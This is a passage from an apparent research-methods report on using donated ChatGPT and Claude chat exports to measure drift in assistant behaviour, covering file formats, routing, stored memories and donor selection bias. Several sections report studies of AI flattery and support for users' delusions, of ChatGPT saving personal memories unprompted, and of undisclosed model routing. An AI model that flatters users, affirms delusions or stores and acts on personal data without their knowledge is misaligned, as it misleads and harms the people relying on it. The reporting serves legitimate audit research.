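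Some converters discard each message's model label. *Chat Import Schema*, the documentation for Create Context Graph, a tool that imports chat histories into a database, describes only a default model for each conversation. Ammari and colleagues' dataset has a row for each exchange, with the conversation title and identifier, a time, the student's text and the reply. It has no column for the model, although ChatGPT offered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during most of the study period. Researchers studying drift should therefore work from the original JSON or check that their converter keeps model_slug. Even then, some labels will be missing or too general to identify a model version.

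### Ratings, tools and voice

A rating in message_feedback.json includes the identifier of its conversation, so researchers can find the chat it belongs to. But the entry shown in *ChatGPT Export Format* doesn't specify which reply was rated, so a thumbs-down in a thread with twenty replies might refer to any of them. Researchers can use the time of the rating to narrow down the candidates, since people probably rate most replies soon after reading them. They can also check whether the entry's own identifier matches that of a message.

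Tool use is easier to detect because search results, text extracted from an uploaded file, and program output each have their own content type. A researcher can separate replies that followed a web search from replies written without one. This helps measure drift because searching may change the length and tone of a reply, and ChatGPT did not always have a search feature.

The parent links also connect a tool's output to the request that led to it. The person who posted the 2024 sample wanted to match ChatGPT's images to their prompts. The node for an image contained the prompt sent to the image generator, but what the user had typed was several steps back up the tree.

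One turn can contain several assistant messages, so counting messages can overstate the number of replies. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, may leave a message of type "thoughts", a recap of how long it thought, and a call to a tool, all before the final reply. If researchers count each of these as a reply, a donor who switches to a reasoning model appears to get more replies per question. If they include the reasoning in the text, the replies also appear much longer. Researchers should therefore select the visible answer in each turn and label the other messages separately.

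Custom instructions, the standing preferences that a user writes for all chats, appear in the file with the role "user", so a parser has to use their content type, user_editable_context, to separate them from prompts. They are worth keeping because they show part of the accumulated context behind a reply.

Published message counts therefore depend on how each study defined a message. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the four-country histories described earlier, includes messages from tools. In Ammari and colleagues' dataset, each row pairs a prompt with its reply.

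Researchers need to test separately for spoken conversations, because a parser built for typed chats may miss them. One import tool needed a separate update to support ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, according to Obsidian Stats' *Nexus AI Chat Importer*. The script in the *Decoding Exported Data* thread would probably miss spoken conversations, because it reads only messages of the plain text type. It also takes only the first item in each message's list of parts, so it can cut a message short. A researcher can hold a brief voice conversation on a test account, export it and see how the file marks it.

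### What Claude's export contains

Claude's export is simpler to read but records less about how each reply was produced. According to Anthropic, by late November 2026 it also included saved monthly recaps, with some exceptions.

The most detailed outside description of the files is Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, which the project checked in February 2026 against a real export of 90 conversations. That export had four files:

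- conversations.json contains the chats.
- memories.json contains what Claude has stored about the user, as one block of text for ordinary chats and another for each project. A project is a workspace with its own instructions and documents.
- projects.json contains the name, description, instructions and documents of each project.
- users.json contains the user's name, email address and phone number.

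Each conversation has an identifier, a name, a summary, start and update times, and a list of messages called chat_messages. Each message has a time and a sender, either "human" or "assistant". Its content field is a list of blocks, and Portable AI Memory lists five observed types: text, thinking, a tool call, a tool result, and an internal record of how much text the model could still use. Blocks may have start and stop times, so researchers can sometimes measure how long Claude spent on each part of a reply.

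The message text can appear twice, once in a field called text and again in the content blocks. A parser that reads both will double the length of the reply. Tool results can also inflate the count of prompts, because some messages from "human" contain only tool results, which the user didn't type. A parser called pond has a special rule for these messages in *claude_ai_export.rs*.

The parser can't always match a tool result to the call that produced it. Anthropic's documentation for a separate interface, which organisations use to retrieve their members' chats, describes an identifier that links results to calls. According to comments in pond's code, the consumer export has no usable link of this kind, and the field is empty in Portable AI Memory's sample. Documentation for one way of retrieving Claude's data therefore can't be relied on to describe another.

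### Model labels, branches and projects in Claude's files

Claude's export appears to have no model label on messages or conversations. Portable AI Memory's list of fields has none, pond reads none, and both LLM Conversations Viewer and Create Context Graph record a model for ChatGPT but not for Claude. A parser that reads no model label is weak evidence, since its developer may have ignored a field that seemed unimportant. Portable AI Memory's list is stronger evidence, because it includes even fields that were always empty and would probably have included a model field. The only dated observation is from February 2026, so researchers should check every new export for a label.

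If a reply has no model label, a researcher can tell when Claude replied but not which model wrote the reply. Release dates narrow the possibilities, but Claude offers several models at once and lets users switch between them. A block of thinking text shows that Claude reasoned before answering, but many Claude models can do this, so it doesn't identify the model.

Claude's export also has no branches. Portable AI Memory describes the conversations as linear, and the messages have no parent links. But Claude's users, like ChatGPT's, can edit prompts and retry replies, so the export must either omit the discarded versions or mix them in with the final ones. It is unclear from the available descriptions which it does, and the difference affects any count of replies. Researchers could find out in a few minutes by editing one prompt and retrying one reply in a test account, then exporting the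 chat and counting the messages. In donated files, two replies in a row with no prompt between them would suggest that discarded versions are included.

The export includes project instructions, which are useful because they are part of the accumulated context. But the observed conversation fields don't include a project identifier. If the bookkeeper uses project instructions to tell Claude to be blunt about her drafts, a researcher can read them but can't tell from those fields which chats they affected.

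Artifacts are the documents and small programs that Claude creates in a panel next to the chat. None of the observed exports has a separate file for them, so any artifact text in an export has to be inside a message, as ordinary text or as the input to a tool call. Researchers who measure reply length should decide in advance whether to count artifact text, because a two-line reply may come with a ten-page document.

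### ChatGPT and Claude compared

The Claude entries describe exports from about February 2026, except the entry on uploaded files, which comes from Anthropic's page of late November. The ChatGPT entries combine observations from 2024 to autumn 2026.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation file | conversations.json, or numbered files | conversations.json |
| Order of messages | Tree with parent and child links | Plain list |
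| Edited prompts and regenerated replies | Separate branches | No branches; treatment of old versions unclear |
| Model label on a reply | model_slug, where present | None observed |
| Default model of a conversation | default_model_slug, sometimes "auto" or empty | None observed |
| Time of a message | Unix seconds | Written date and time in UTC |
| Reasoning | Separate messages, absent from some exports since June 2026 | Blocks inside a message |
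| Tool use | Separate messages in the tree | Blocks inside a message, with no usable link from result to call |
| Ratings | message_feedback.json | None observed |
| Stored memory | Updates appear within conversations | memories.json, with no dates observed |
| Projects | Workspace files in their own folders | projects.json, with no link from chats observed |
| Canvases (ChatGPT) and artifacts (Claude) | Workspace files and messages | No separate file observed |
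| Uploaded files | Often included | Not included |

### Checks to run when a file arrives

The first check is whether the archive is complete. If a ChatGPT export has a manifest, a script can compare the file paths and sizes it lists with the files received. This can show that a donor uploaded only one of four numbered files, but not that OpenAI left conversations out of the export, because the manifest lists only what OpenAI exported.

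People who donate twice, as some did for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, supply duplicate conversations. Researchers should match conversations by identifier, because titles repeat and may be empty. In a Claude export mentioned in pond's code, 225 of 1,488 conversations had no name. Researchers should also compare identifiers across donors, in case one person has joined the study under two names.

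When two archives contain different versions of a chat, the newer one may be less complete. Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.06.003-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT exports since June have lacked generated images and even whole turns, and advises users to keep their older files. A program described in *Open-source tool for improving ChatGPT data exports* compares two exports and keeps the latest version of every conversation that changed, so it can lose content when the later file is incomplete. Merging the two versions message by message, and recording which export each message came from, is safer.

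Time zones can put a message in the wrong month. The bookkeeper's first prompt in the example has the timestamp 1746052200, which is 22:30 on 30 April 2025 in UTC but 00:30 on 1 May in Germany. The script in the *Decoding Exported Data* thread uses the time zone of whatever computer runs it, so two research teams could get different monthly totals from the same file. Researchers should store every time in UTC and convert to the donor's local time only to study something like late-night use. They also need to check for messages with no timestamp, because a program that replaces a missing time with zero dates the message to 1970.

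For each donor and month, researchers should calculate the share of replies that have no model label. If that share jumps, any comparison between models across that date uses differently selected replies before and after it. Filling in the missing labels with the conversation's default model would hide the problem.

Researchers need to record when each donor requested the export, because the format changes. Martian Software's *All ChatKeeper Releases* lists three updates made between February and June 2026 in response to changes in ChatGPT's format. OpenAI rearranged the messages inside the file in late May, and in June the reasoning disappeared, at least from the exports that the developer examined. A study that recruited donors from April to July could therefore receive records of the same period of use in several formats. If its early donors happened to be heavier users, researchers could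 mistake a change in format for a difference between heavy and light users.

Parsers can hide these changes because their developers design them to keep running when they encounter unknown content. The converter behind *Data Models* puts unknown content types in a general category, and pond saves unknown blocks as text. Both choices preserve data, but pond's could add lines of machine code to what looks like Claude's reply. Researchers should count every content type and field name in each new file and investigate any that appear or disappear.

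Gaps are the hardest fault to interpret. A month without chats may mean a holiday, a deleted history or a move to another account. A script can also look for prompts that have no reply. A few are normal, since users stop replies and connections fail. If they cluster in exports requested in the same weeks, the export process probably caused them, and the donors should request new ones.

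## What the export files leave out

Even a complete, correctly parsed export contains only part of what shaped each reply. When the bookkeeper asks ChatGPT about a letter, the answer depends on her prompt, instructions from OpenAI that she never sees, the version of the model running that day, whatever the assistant has stored about her, and chance. For a study of drift, the most serious omissions are the provider's changes, because they can alter replies for many donors at once without leaving any mark in their files.

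### The provider's hidden instructions

Providers start conversations with a system prompt, a block of text that users don't see. It can set how warm the model sounds or when it searches the web, and the provider can change it overnight without retraining the model. These instructions appear to be absent from both ChatGPT's and Claude's exports. ChatGPT's file contains messages with the role "system", which *Data Models* describes as system-generated context, but no outside description of the format shows OpenAI's own instructions there. The script in the *Decoding Exported Data* thread keeps only the system messages with a user flag and labels them "Custom user info". A readable system message may therefore contain only the donor's preferences.

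The same model can behave very differently in different products. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through the API, which programmers use to send text to a model directly. OpenAI's documentation presents the two as the same model. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or manic ideas for 20 turns, and research assistants scored how often and how strongly each reply showed behaviours such as flattery or support for a delusion. The average score for harmful behaviours was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. GPT-4o also referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT. For GPT-5, the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction.

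These averages come from only 14 conversations per version, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the system prompt, safety filters or a difference in the models caused the gap. A model label describes only part of the system that produced a response.

A researcher who sees the same model label in 2025 and 2026 may conclude that the user changed and the provider didn't. That would be wrong if OpenAI had added an instruction telling ChatGPT to be more encouraging. Researchers can sometimes recover part of the old instructions from other sources. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* cites a copy of GPT-5's instructions from a public collection of leaked prompts, but outsiders can't confirm that such copies are complete or that every user's chats had the same instructions. Anthropic began publishing the main instructions for its Claude apps in 2024, so researchers can date some of the changes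 to Claude.

### The model version behind an unchanged label

A provider can also replace a model and keep its name. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counts 641 days between GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and its retirement in February 2026. OpenAI updated the model during that time, including with an April 2025 version that it withdrew for being too flattering. Replies from any of these versions may carry the label gpt-4o. The most recent dated copy that OpenAI offers is from November 2024, so outsiders can't test later versions.

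Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour changed sharply while its name stayed the same. They compared their API tests from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as disagreeing or suggesting professional support). By October, the balance had reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, so a difference in testing procedure is unlikely to explain the change.

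An update may explain the reversal. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, and undesired responses fell by 65 to 80%. The tests ran at about the same time, but nobody has shown that they used the updated model. Researchers with donated files that span 3 October can check whether the stored label changed that day.

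Researchers can partly recover the exact model version from the dates in release notes, but these cover only the updates a provider chooses to announce.

Comparing different model labels can mislead too. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used a judge model to rate the risk in donated health conversations, 92.7% of which involved only one major model. Among these, the share rated high-risk rose at each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, in all four countries. The same order appeared within the histories of people who had used consecutive models. This does not establish that each new model was more dangerous than the last, because the GPT-3.5 conversations are mostly older, and comparing labels therefore also compares periods with different hidden instructions, features and stored memories. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of a model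 from the effect of the period when it was in use.

### Automatic routing

With automatic routing, the provider's software chooses which model answers a message, sometimes overriding the user's selection. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected", as quoted by Wu. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system. In his statement, reproduced on the blog of the programmer Willison (2025), he explained that routing happens message by message and that each switch is temporary.

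Suppose a bookkeeper selects GPT-4o, which answers her question about an invoice. She then writes that her sister has stopped speaking to her. The system classifies this message as emotional and sends it to a different model. When she returns to the invoice, GPT-4o can answer again. According to the news site The Decoder, users could find out about a switch only by asking ChatGPT which model was active.

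It is uncertain what the export file records after such a switch. The closest evidence is *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, in which a pseudonymous ChatGPT user, Lex (2025), examined the technical data behind 48 exchanges. For the switched replies, the model_slug field contained "gpt-5-chat-safety", the name of a model that OpenAI had not documented. Other fields showed that an "autoswitcher" was on and had chosen the model. In one pair of messages, a plain request to condense the last reply went to GPT-5, while a similar request that opened with praise and the assistant's nickname went to the safety model.

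This suggests that model_slug names the model that answered, not the one the user selected. But the data come from one person's account, and Lex doesn't show that they came from an export file. OpenAI could also have changed the system since. A researcher can test this by sending a neutral message and an emotional one from a study account, then exporting the chat. In donated files, a reply whose label differs from the conversation's default may have been routed, or the donor may have switched models by hand.

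Routing can distort a comparison even when every label is correct. Suppose a donor sends 100 prompts a month to GPT-4o, 20 of them emotional, and it praises her in half of its replies to the emotional prompts and 10% of its replies to the rest. It therefore praises her in 18 of 100 replies. If routing then sends all 20 emotional prompts to another model, GPT-4o answers the remaining 80 and praises her in 8, or 10%. GPT-4o appears to have become less flattering, although it hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore analyse all replies to a type of prompt together before splitting them by label. If they exclude unfamiliar labels such as "gpt-5-chat-safety", they will lose many of the emotional conversations.

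### Sampling settings and chance

A language model usually produces different replies to the same prompt because it chooses each piece of text partly at random. Sampling settings control this choice. The best known is temperature, and a higher temperature makes unlikely wording more common. Programmers can often set the temperature through the API, but ChatGPT's users can't see the value the provider chose.

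The settings appear to be absent from ChatGPT's export. *Data Models* lists no field for them, although a message's metadata can hold unlisted fields. Images may be an exception, since a 2024 sample in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json* includes a seed, the number that fixes an image generator's random choices. The known text formats have no equivalent field.

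Random variation is easy to mistake for drift. If a model praises the user in 30% of its replies to a prompt, two independent replies will differ on this 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A pair of replies is therefore very weak evidence of change, even if they were written a year apart. Averaging over hundreds of replies removes most of the problem, unless the provider has also changed the settings. A higher temperature could make the assistant's style more varied without any change to the model.

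### Experiments on some users

Providers test changes on some users before releasing them to everyone. OpenAI, for example, described routing as a test. Two donors whose exports show the same model label in the same week could therefore have used different versions of ChatGPT.

The files may contain traces of such tests, but they aren't known to contain a history of them. According to *ChatGPT Export Format*, user_settings.json contains feature flags, which turn functions on or off for an account. The flags don't show why a function is on, and a flag from January 2026 can't show which version the bookkeeper had in March 2025.

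Researchers who can't tell which donors were in an experiment may mistake its effects for differences between donors. If 6 of 60 donors were in a test of a warmer assistant, and those 6 happened to be mostly students, a researcher might report that students elicit more flattery. An abrupt change in a few archives during the same week would suggest an experiment, but a few donors starting similar new projects could produce the same pattern.

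### Recovering stored memories

Past memories can be partly recovered from ChatGPT's export, because ChatGPT saves them with a tool called "bio", whose messages appear in the conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used these messages to reconstruct the memories ChatGPT had saved for 80 of the InVivoGPT donors. The researchers searched for bio messages containing the phrase "model set context updated". From each, they followed the parent link to ChatGPT's request to the tool, which contained the text of the memory, and then to the user's message before it.

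The researchers found 2,050 memories in 1,058 conversations from 65 of the 80 donors. To see who had initiated each memory, they searched the users' messages for commands such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". Such a command preceded 84 of the memories, or 4%, and 25 donors had given at least one such command. The researchers attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT acting on its own.

The search behind that split may have missed some requests. The example commands in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 donors with memories wrote mainly in other languages. A search for fixed phrases could also miss a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The true share of requested memories may be higher than 4%, though it would have to be many times higher to overturn the finding that ChatGPT initiated most memories.

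GPT-4o then classified the contents. It found personal data as defined by the GDPR in 28% of memories. In 7%, it found data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. It labelled 52% as referring to the user's state of mind, usually a wish or goal. Two researchers checked 100 entries for the legal categories, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 74% of the time on average, so the first two figures are approximate. Agreement on the psychological categories was 93%.

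GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stated directly in the user's history or paraphrased from it. It found no support there for another 4%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. ChatGPT sometimes guessed, as when it saved that a user liked Nirvana after they asked for similar bands.

This method's great advantage for a study of drift is that it dates memories. If ChatGPT saved a note in May 2025 that the bookkeeper doubts her abilities, a researcher can compare its replies before and after. The method recovers what ChatGPT saved, but a researcher also needs to know what it used. The available descriptions of the format don't mention a list of the memories the model received for a particular reply. ChatGPT may or may not have included the note about her self-doubt when it answered a tax question in June.

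The list of saved memories may also differ from the memories stored on a given day. The bookkeeper could delete an entry in her settings, probably without creating a bio message in any chat. If she deletes the chat in which ChatGPT saved a memory, the record of saving it presumably disappears too, but the memory may remain. The 15 donors without recovered memories may have switched the feature off, or the search may have missed theirs.

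Other stored information may also influence a reply. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that deleting something from ChatGPT's memory summaries may not remove it from the chat history, which the assistant can also draw on. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial AI agents, uses "internal memory" to mean stored information that users can't reach through the deletion controls. Donors may not be able to list this information either.

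An assistant's behaviour can change because it has accumulated notes about a user, and a researcher who ignores this memory may wrongly attribute the change to a model update. The researcher may also make the opposite mistake and assume that a relevant memory caused a change because it was saved shortly before. The first mistake is harder to avoid with Claude, because the observed exports contain only the current memory text, without dates.

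Past custom instructions are easier to recover from ChatGPT's files, since they can appear inside each conversation. Parsers should check both the content type for custom instructions and system messages with the user flag. An old conversation may not always keep the instructions that applied at the time. If a donor remembers rewriting her instructions in 2025 but the file has the same text throughout, the export may have inserted the current version into every conversation.

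### Deleted and temporary chats

The export probably omits deleted chats, as well as temporary chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of the user's history. OpenAI describes the ZIP file as containing "your chat history and other relevant account data" and doesn't mention either kind. Researchers can check this for a given month by deleting one chat and holding one temporary chat in a test account, then exporting its data.

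*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* reports that ChatGPT users can't delete a single prompt without deleting the whole conversation. Deletions are therefore hard to spot, because the remaining conversations look intact. If ratings survive deletion, one clue would be a rating whose conversation identifier matches no chat in the file. Another would be a reply that mentions a personal detail, such as a divorce, that appears in no surviving chat or memory.

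Missing chats can make a person's use seem to change. If the bookkeeper starts using temporary chats for worries about her health, the subject disappears from her archive, and a researcher may conclude that she stopped asking about it. The replies that remain are mostly about tax, so ChatGPT may also appear to have become more businesslike. Some donors delete chats just before donating, which removes sensitive subjects from every period.

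### Other assistants

An export from one provider doesn't show the donor's use of another unless she mentions it in a chat. Moving some subjects to Claude can therefore distort her ChatGPT archive, just as moving them to a work account can. A donor who switches to Gemini altogether may look as if she has stopped using chatbots.

Experience with another assistant can also change a donor's prompts. If the bookkeeper learns from using Claude to attach an example of the style she wants, her ChatGPT prompts may become longer and more precise from one week to the next. A researcher who measures experience by tenure, the time since a donor's first ChatGPT conversation, would miss her experience with Claude and might attribute the change to a new ChatGPT feature.

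### The same prompt a year later

Suppose a bookkeeper asks ChatGPT "Is this email too harsh?" on 14 January 2025 and again on 14 January 2026, each time in a new conversation and with the same email to a client who hasn't paid. Both replies have the label gpt-4o. In 2025 ChatGPT replies, "Yes, the last sentence sounds like a threat." In 2026 it replies, "You've handled this with real grace! Perhaps soften the ending."

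The file rules out some explanations. The wording of the prompt didn't change, and neither reply followed earlier messages in the same chat. If the file also has her custom instructions from both dates, the researcher can compare those. The file alone can't exclude any of the following:

- OpenAI had replaced the version of GPT-4o behind the label.
- OpenAI had rewritten the system prompt or changed the sampling settings.
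- Her account was in an experiment on one of the two dates.
- ChatGPT used a stored memory about her self-doubt, or information from earlier chats, in the second reply.
- The model could have given either reply on either date, and chance decided.
- Routing sent one of the prompts to another model and the label didn't show it.

More pairs like this from the same donor would make chance a less likely explanation. But the researcher would still need information from outside the file to distinguish a model update from accumulated memories, since the effects of both can last for months.

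### What to record at donation time

Researchers can collect some of the missing information while the donor is still available, but existing surveys often cover little of it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that the survey for the four-country histories recorded age, gender and country. Most donors could provide the following records in a few extra minutes.

| Record | What it adds | What it can't show |
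|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of settings | Current plan, selected model, tone settings, custom instructions, and whether memory is on | Earlier settings, unless the donor remembers changing them |
| A copy of the memory list | Saved memories to compare with those recovered from the file | Internal memory, and which entries shaped a reply |
| A short survey | Other assistants used, approximate dates and purposes, and use of temporary or deleted chats | Exact dates and amounts of use |
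| A log of release notes, kept by the researchers | Dates of announced changes to models, routing and memory | Unannounced changes and most experiments |

The screenshots and the memory list should be from the same day as the export request. If the donor takes them a week later, ChatGPT may have saved new memories in between, and the list in her account will differ from the memories recovered from the export just because of the delay. When an entry appears in the account but not among the recovered memories, the researchers can ask whether she deleted a chat. Comparing the two lists also checks the recovery method.

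People remember events better than percentages, so the survey should ask questions like "When did you first use Claude, and what for?" rather than "What share of your chats were with ChatGPT?" Researchers can also show each donor a timeline of their monthly activity and ask about any sudden drop.

Researchers should keep dated copies of release notes, as they do of the help pages, and recheck the log for earlier months. OpenAI's document describing the 3 October 2025 update is dated 27 October, so a log completed in mid-October could not have included it.

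Studies can also ask each donor to send the same short prompt once in an ordinary chat and once in a temporary chat, with the same model selected, and copy both replies into the survey. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep earlier conversations from affecting their results. If researchers confirm with the study account that temporary chats also exclude memories and custom instructions, the average difference between the two replies across many donors estimates how much accumulated context affects the answers. A single donor's difference could easily be due to chance.

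## Recruiting donors and measuring who is missing

Most people who are asked to donate their chatbot history never do. Some refuse, often because of privacy fears, and others agree but don't finish the export. If donors use the assistant differently from the rest, the study has selection bias. Researchers can't see the missing histories, but they can count the people they lose at each step and compare those people's known characteristics with the donors'.

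### A recruitment funnel from start to finish

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* describes its recruitment in more detail than most donation studies. In winter 2026 the researchers recruited donors through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To enter, people had to have completed more than ten Prolific studies and told Prolific that they used ChatGPT. Of those who entered, 4,600 answered two further questions about how long and how often they had used their account.

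| Step | People | Share of previous step | Share of the 4,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered both questions | 4,600 | – | 100% |
| Used ChatGPT at least weekly and for at least a month | 2,884 | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Donated a ChatGPT history | 767 | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Returned months later to donate other records | 425 | 55.4% | 9.2% |
| Had usable records | 408 | 96.0% | 8.9% |

The eligibility rules excluded 1,716 people, 1,615 of them because they used ChatGPT less than once a week. Of the 2,884 eligible people, 2,117 did not donate. The published total doesn't separate those who refused from those who agreed and then gave up.

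In the summer the researchers asked the 767 donors for their Prolific submission records, which list the studies a person has taken part in. They received 425 uploads, which they call "ChatGPT histories" in one sentence of the appendix but describe as Prolific records in the rest of the paper. The study therefore can't be used to compare two exports of the same ChatGPT account.

When researchers ask for data at the end of a survey, usually no more than 25% of respondents donate (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025, *Can’t get enough data?*). Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024, *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*) asked more than 900 German Facebook users for two packages of their data. Around 80% were willing, but only about a third of those succeeded in donating, or roughly 27% of everyone asked. In a 2024 talk at the US National Academies, Keusch put willingness across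 several studies at 30 to 75% and reported that up to half of participants drop out during the donation process.

People who refuse to donate may differ from people who try and fail. In the Facebook study, those who trusted researchers were more likely both to agree and to succeed. A broken download, though, can exclude someone who trusts the researchers completely but has a very large file. Researchers who count only completed donations can't tell whether the people they are missing refused or tried and failed.

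Donation rates also differ between services. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. The study also found that different characteristics predicted donation on each service. If the same is true of chatbots, a difference between ChatGPT donors and Claude donors may come partly from which users completed the export.

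### Why returning donors say little about refusers

The researchers already had chats from all 767 donors, so they could check whether the 425 who returned had used ChatGPT differently from the 342 who didn't. Returners had a median of 0.252 conversations a day and the others 0.259, or about one every four days. Both groups had a median of 1.18 user turns a day. A slightly larger share of returners had used ChatGPT for over a year (63.8% against 58.8%), but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The groups also differed little in age, gender, ethnicity and country.

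This is good evidence that the second request did not favour heavy users, but it reveals little about the first request, which lost six times as many people. All 767 had already agreed to share their chats and completed the export, so anyone who found that too intrusive or too difficult was missing from both groups. If heavy users had refused the first request twice as often as light users, the 767 would contain too few heavy users, yet the returners and non-returners could still match perfectly. The second request was also less personal, since a list of completed studies reveals less about someone than months of conversation.

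The larger loss was the 2,117 people who dropped out, but they had answered the two questions about their use. Comparing their answers with those of the 767 could show whether daily users were more likely to donate than weekly users, but not whether the missing chats were more emotional or the missing replies more flattering.

### Who donated in a study of companion chatbots

Researchers can learn more about people who refuse to donate by surveying everyone before asking for chats. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a study of American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They enrolled 2,836 people through Prolific, of whom 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 completed the survey. Of those 1,131, 237 (21%) then donated chats for an extra $20. Donors had to install a browser extension, and they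 chose which conversations to share.

The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic was related to the odds of donating, holding the others constant. The table converts their main coefficients into changes in the odds. For characteristics measured on a scale, each change is for a one-unit increase in the researchers' coding.

| Characteristic | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds of donating |
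|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.40 (0.09 to 0.72) | 49% higher |
| Willingness to tell chatbots personal things | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.57) | 46% higher |
| Longer use of Character.AI | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.42) | 28% higher |
| Well-being | −0.19 (−0.32 to −0.07) | 17% lower |
| Intensity of use | −0.57 (−0.75 to −0.38) | 43% lower |

The paper contradicts itself about intensity. The text cites this regression and lists "higher interaction intensity" as a characteristic of donors, but the coefficient is negative, its interval excludes zero, and the note under the table also describes intense users as less likely to donate. The text is therefore probably wrong. Donors may have had higher intensity before adjustment for other characteristics, since longer use and intense use tend to go together, but the text refers only to the adjusted result.

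The intensity scale covers daily time with chatbots, the number of chatbots a person confides in, and feelings such as regret if the chatbots disappeared. People who scored high on this scale donated less, while people who were more willing to confide in chatbots donated more. These results don't justify assuming that donors are either the most or the least attached users.

Intensity was also related to well-being differently in the donated data. Across all 1,131 respondents, more intense use was associated with higher well-being (coefficient 0.27). In the model that used the donated chats, the coefficient was −0.08 and not significant. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the smaller number of donors probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Selection may have contributed, but the second model also included a different measure of companionship and a statistical correction.

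### How donation rates distort an average

Two studies of the same users can err in opposite directions, depending on which users donate. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant. The 100 who rely on it emotionally see flattery in 30% of replies, and the other 900 see it in 10%, so the true average across users is 12%.

| Who donates | Reliant donors | Other donors | Average flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
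| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 12% |
| 10% of reliant users, 30% of others | 10 | 270 | 10.7% |
| 30% of reliant users, 10% of others | 30 | 90 | 15% |

In the second row, the average is (10 × 30% + 270 × 10%) / 280. The archives would contain no sign of the error. Recruiting from a population ten times as large wouldn't help, because the mix of donors would stay the same.

Some of this error cancels when researchers follow the same donors over time. If a model update raises flattery by five percentage points for everyone, both groups of donors show a rise of five points. But if the update raises it by ten points only for reliant users, the true average rise is one point, while the first group shows 0.4 points and the second 2.5. Selection distorts measured drift when an update affects likely and unlikely donors differently. A change to how the assistant responds to distress could easily affect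 them differently.

### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues adjusted their analyses of the donated chats with a Heckman selection model. The economist James Heckman developed the method in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. It has two equations, which for a study of flattery could be:

- Selection: D = a + bZ + u. A person donates if D is above zero.
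- Outcome: F = c + dX + e. Researchers observe F only for donors.

D is a person's inclination to donate, and Z contains known characteristics that affect it, such as age. F is the rate of flattery in the replies the person receives, and X contains known characteristics that affect that rate. Unmeasured influences on D and F are represented by u and e, respectively. Bias arises when u and e are correlated. Loneliness, for instance, might make someone keener to donate and also lead to more flattering replies.

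The standard model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Among donors with given characteristics, average flattery is then c + dX + ρσλ, where ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ depends on how likely the person was to donate. If t = a + bZ, then λ is the height of the standard normal curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t.

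For someone with a 10% chance of donating, λ is about 1.8, and for someone with a 90% chance it is about 0.2. A person who donates despite a low chance of doing so probably had a strong unmeasured reason. If u and e are correlated, that reason also makes her flattery rate unusual. In the two-step version of the method, researchers estimate λ for each donor from the selection equation and then add it to the outcome equation, so that the bias no longer distorts the other coefficients.

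This works well only if Z includes something that affects donation but has no direct effect on flattery. Otherwise λ is calculated from characteristics already in X. For donation probabilities between 10% and 50%, λ as a function of t stays within about 0.03 of a straight line. If older donors see less flattery, the model can hardly separate age's effect on the replies from its effect on who donates. Any separation depends on the slight curve in λ, which comes from the assumption of a normal distribution.

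Zhang and colleagues' selection equation predicted donation from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but all four also appear in their well-being equation, so no variable was used to predict donation alone. As expected with this overlap, the results are imprecise. The donor sample was about a fifth the size of the survey sample, which should make confidence intervals roughly 2.2 times as wide. The interval for intensity, which was not in the selection equation, was 2.4 times as wide as in the survey model, while the interval for relationship status was 4.7 times as wide and the one for the intercept nearly 12 times. The selection equation also left out willingness to confide, although both it and intensity strongly predicted donation in the earlier regression.

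A new study could create the missing variable by randomly offering some people $10 for their history and others $20. The amount can't have affected the replies, because the assistant wrote them before the offer. But it must affect the donation rate. Changes in wording may be too weak to do that, since Keusch and colleagues found that how they framed their request made no difference. Researchers should also check whether higher payment changes which chats people leave out, because the payment would then affect the measured flattery.

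### Rules that require a minimum of use

Most studies exclude light users, whose histories are too short to show change. The rules vary widely.

| Study | Minimum use |
|---|---|
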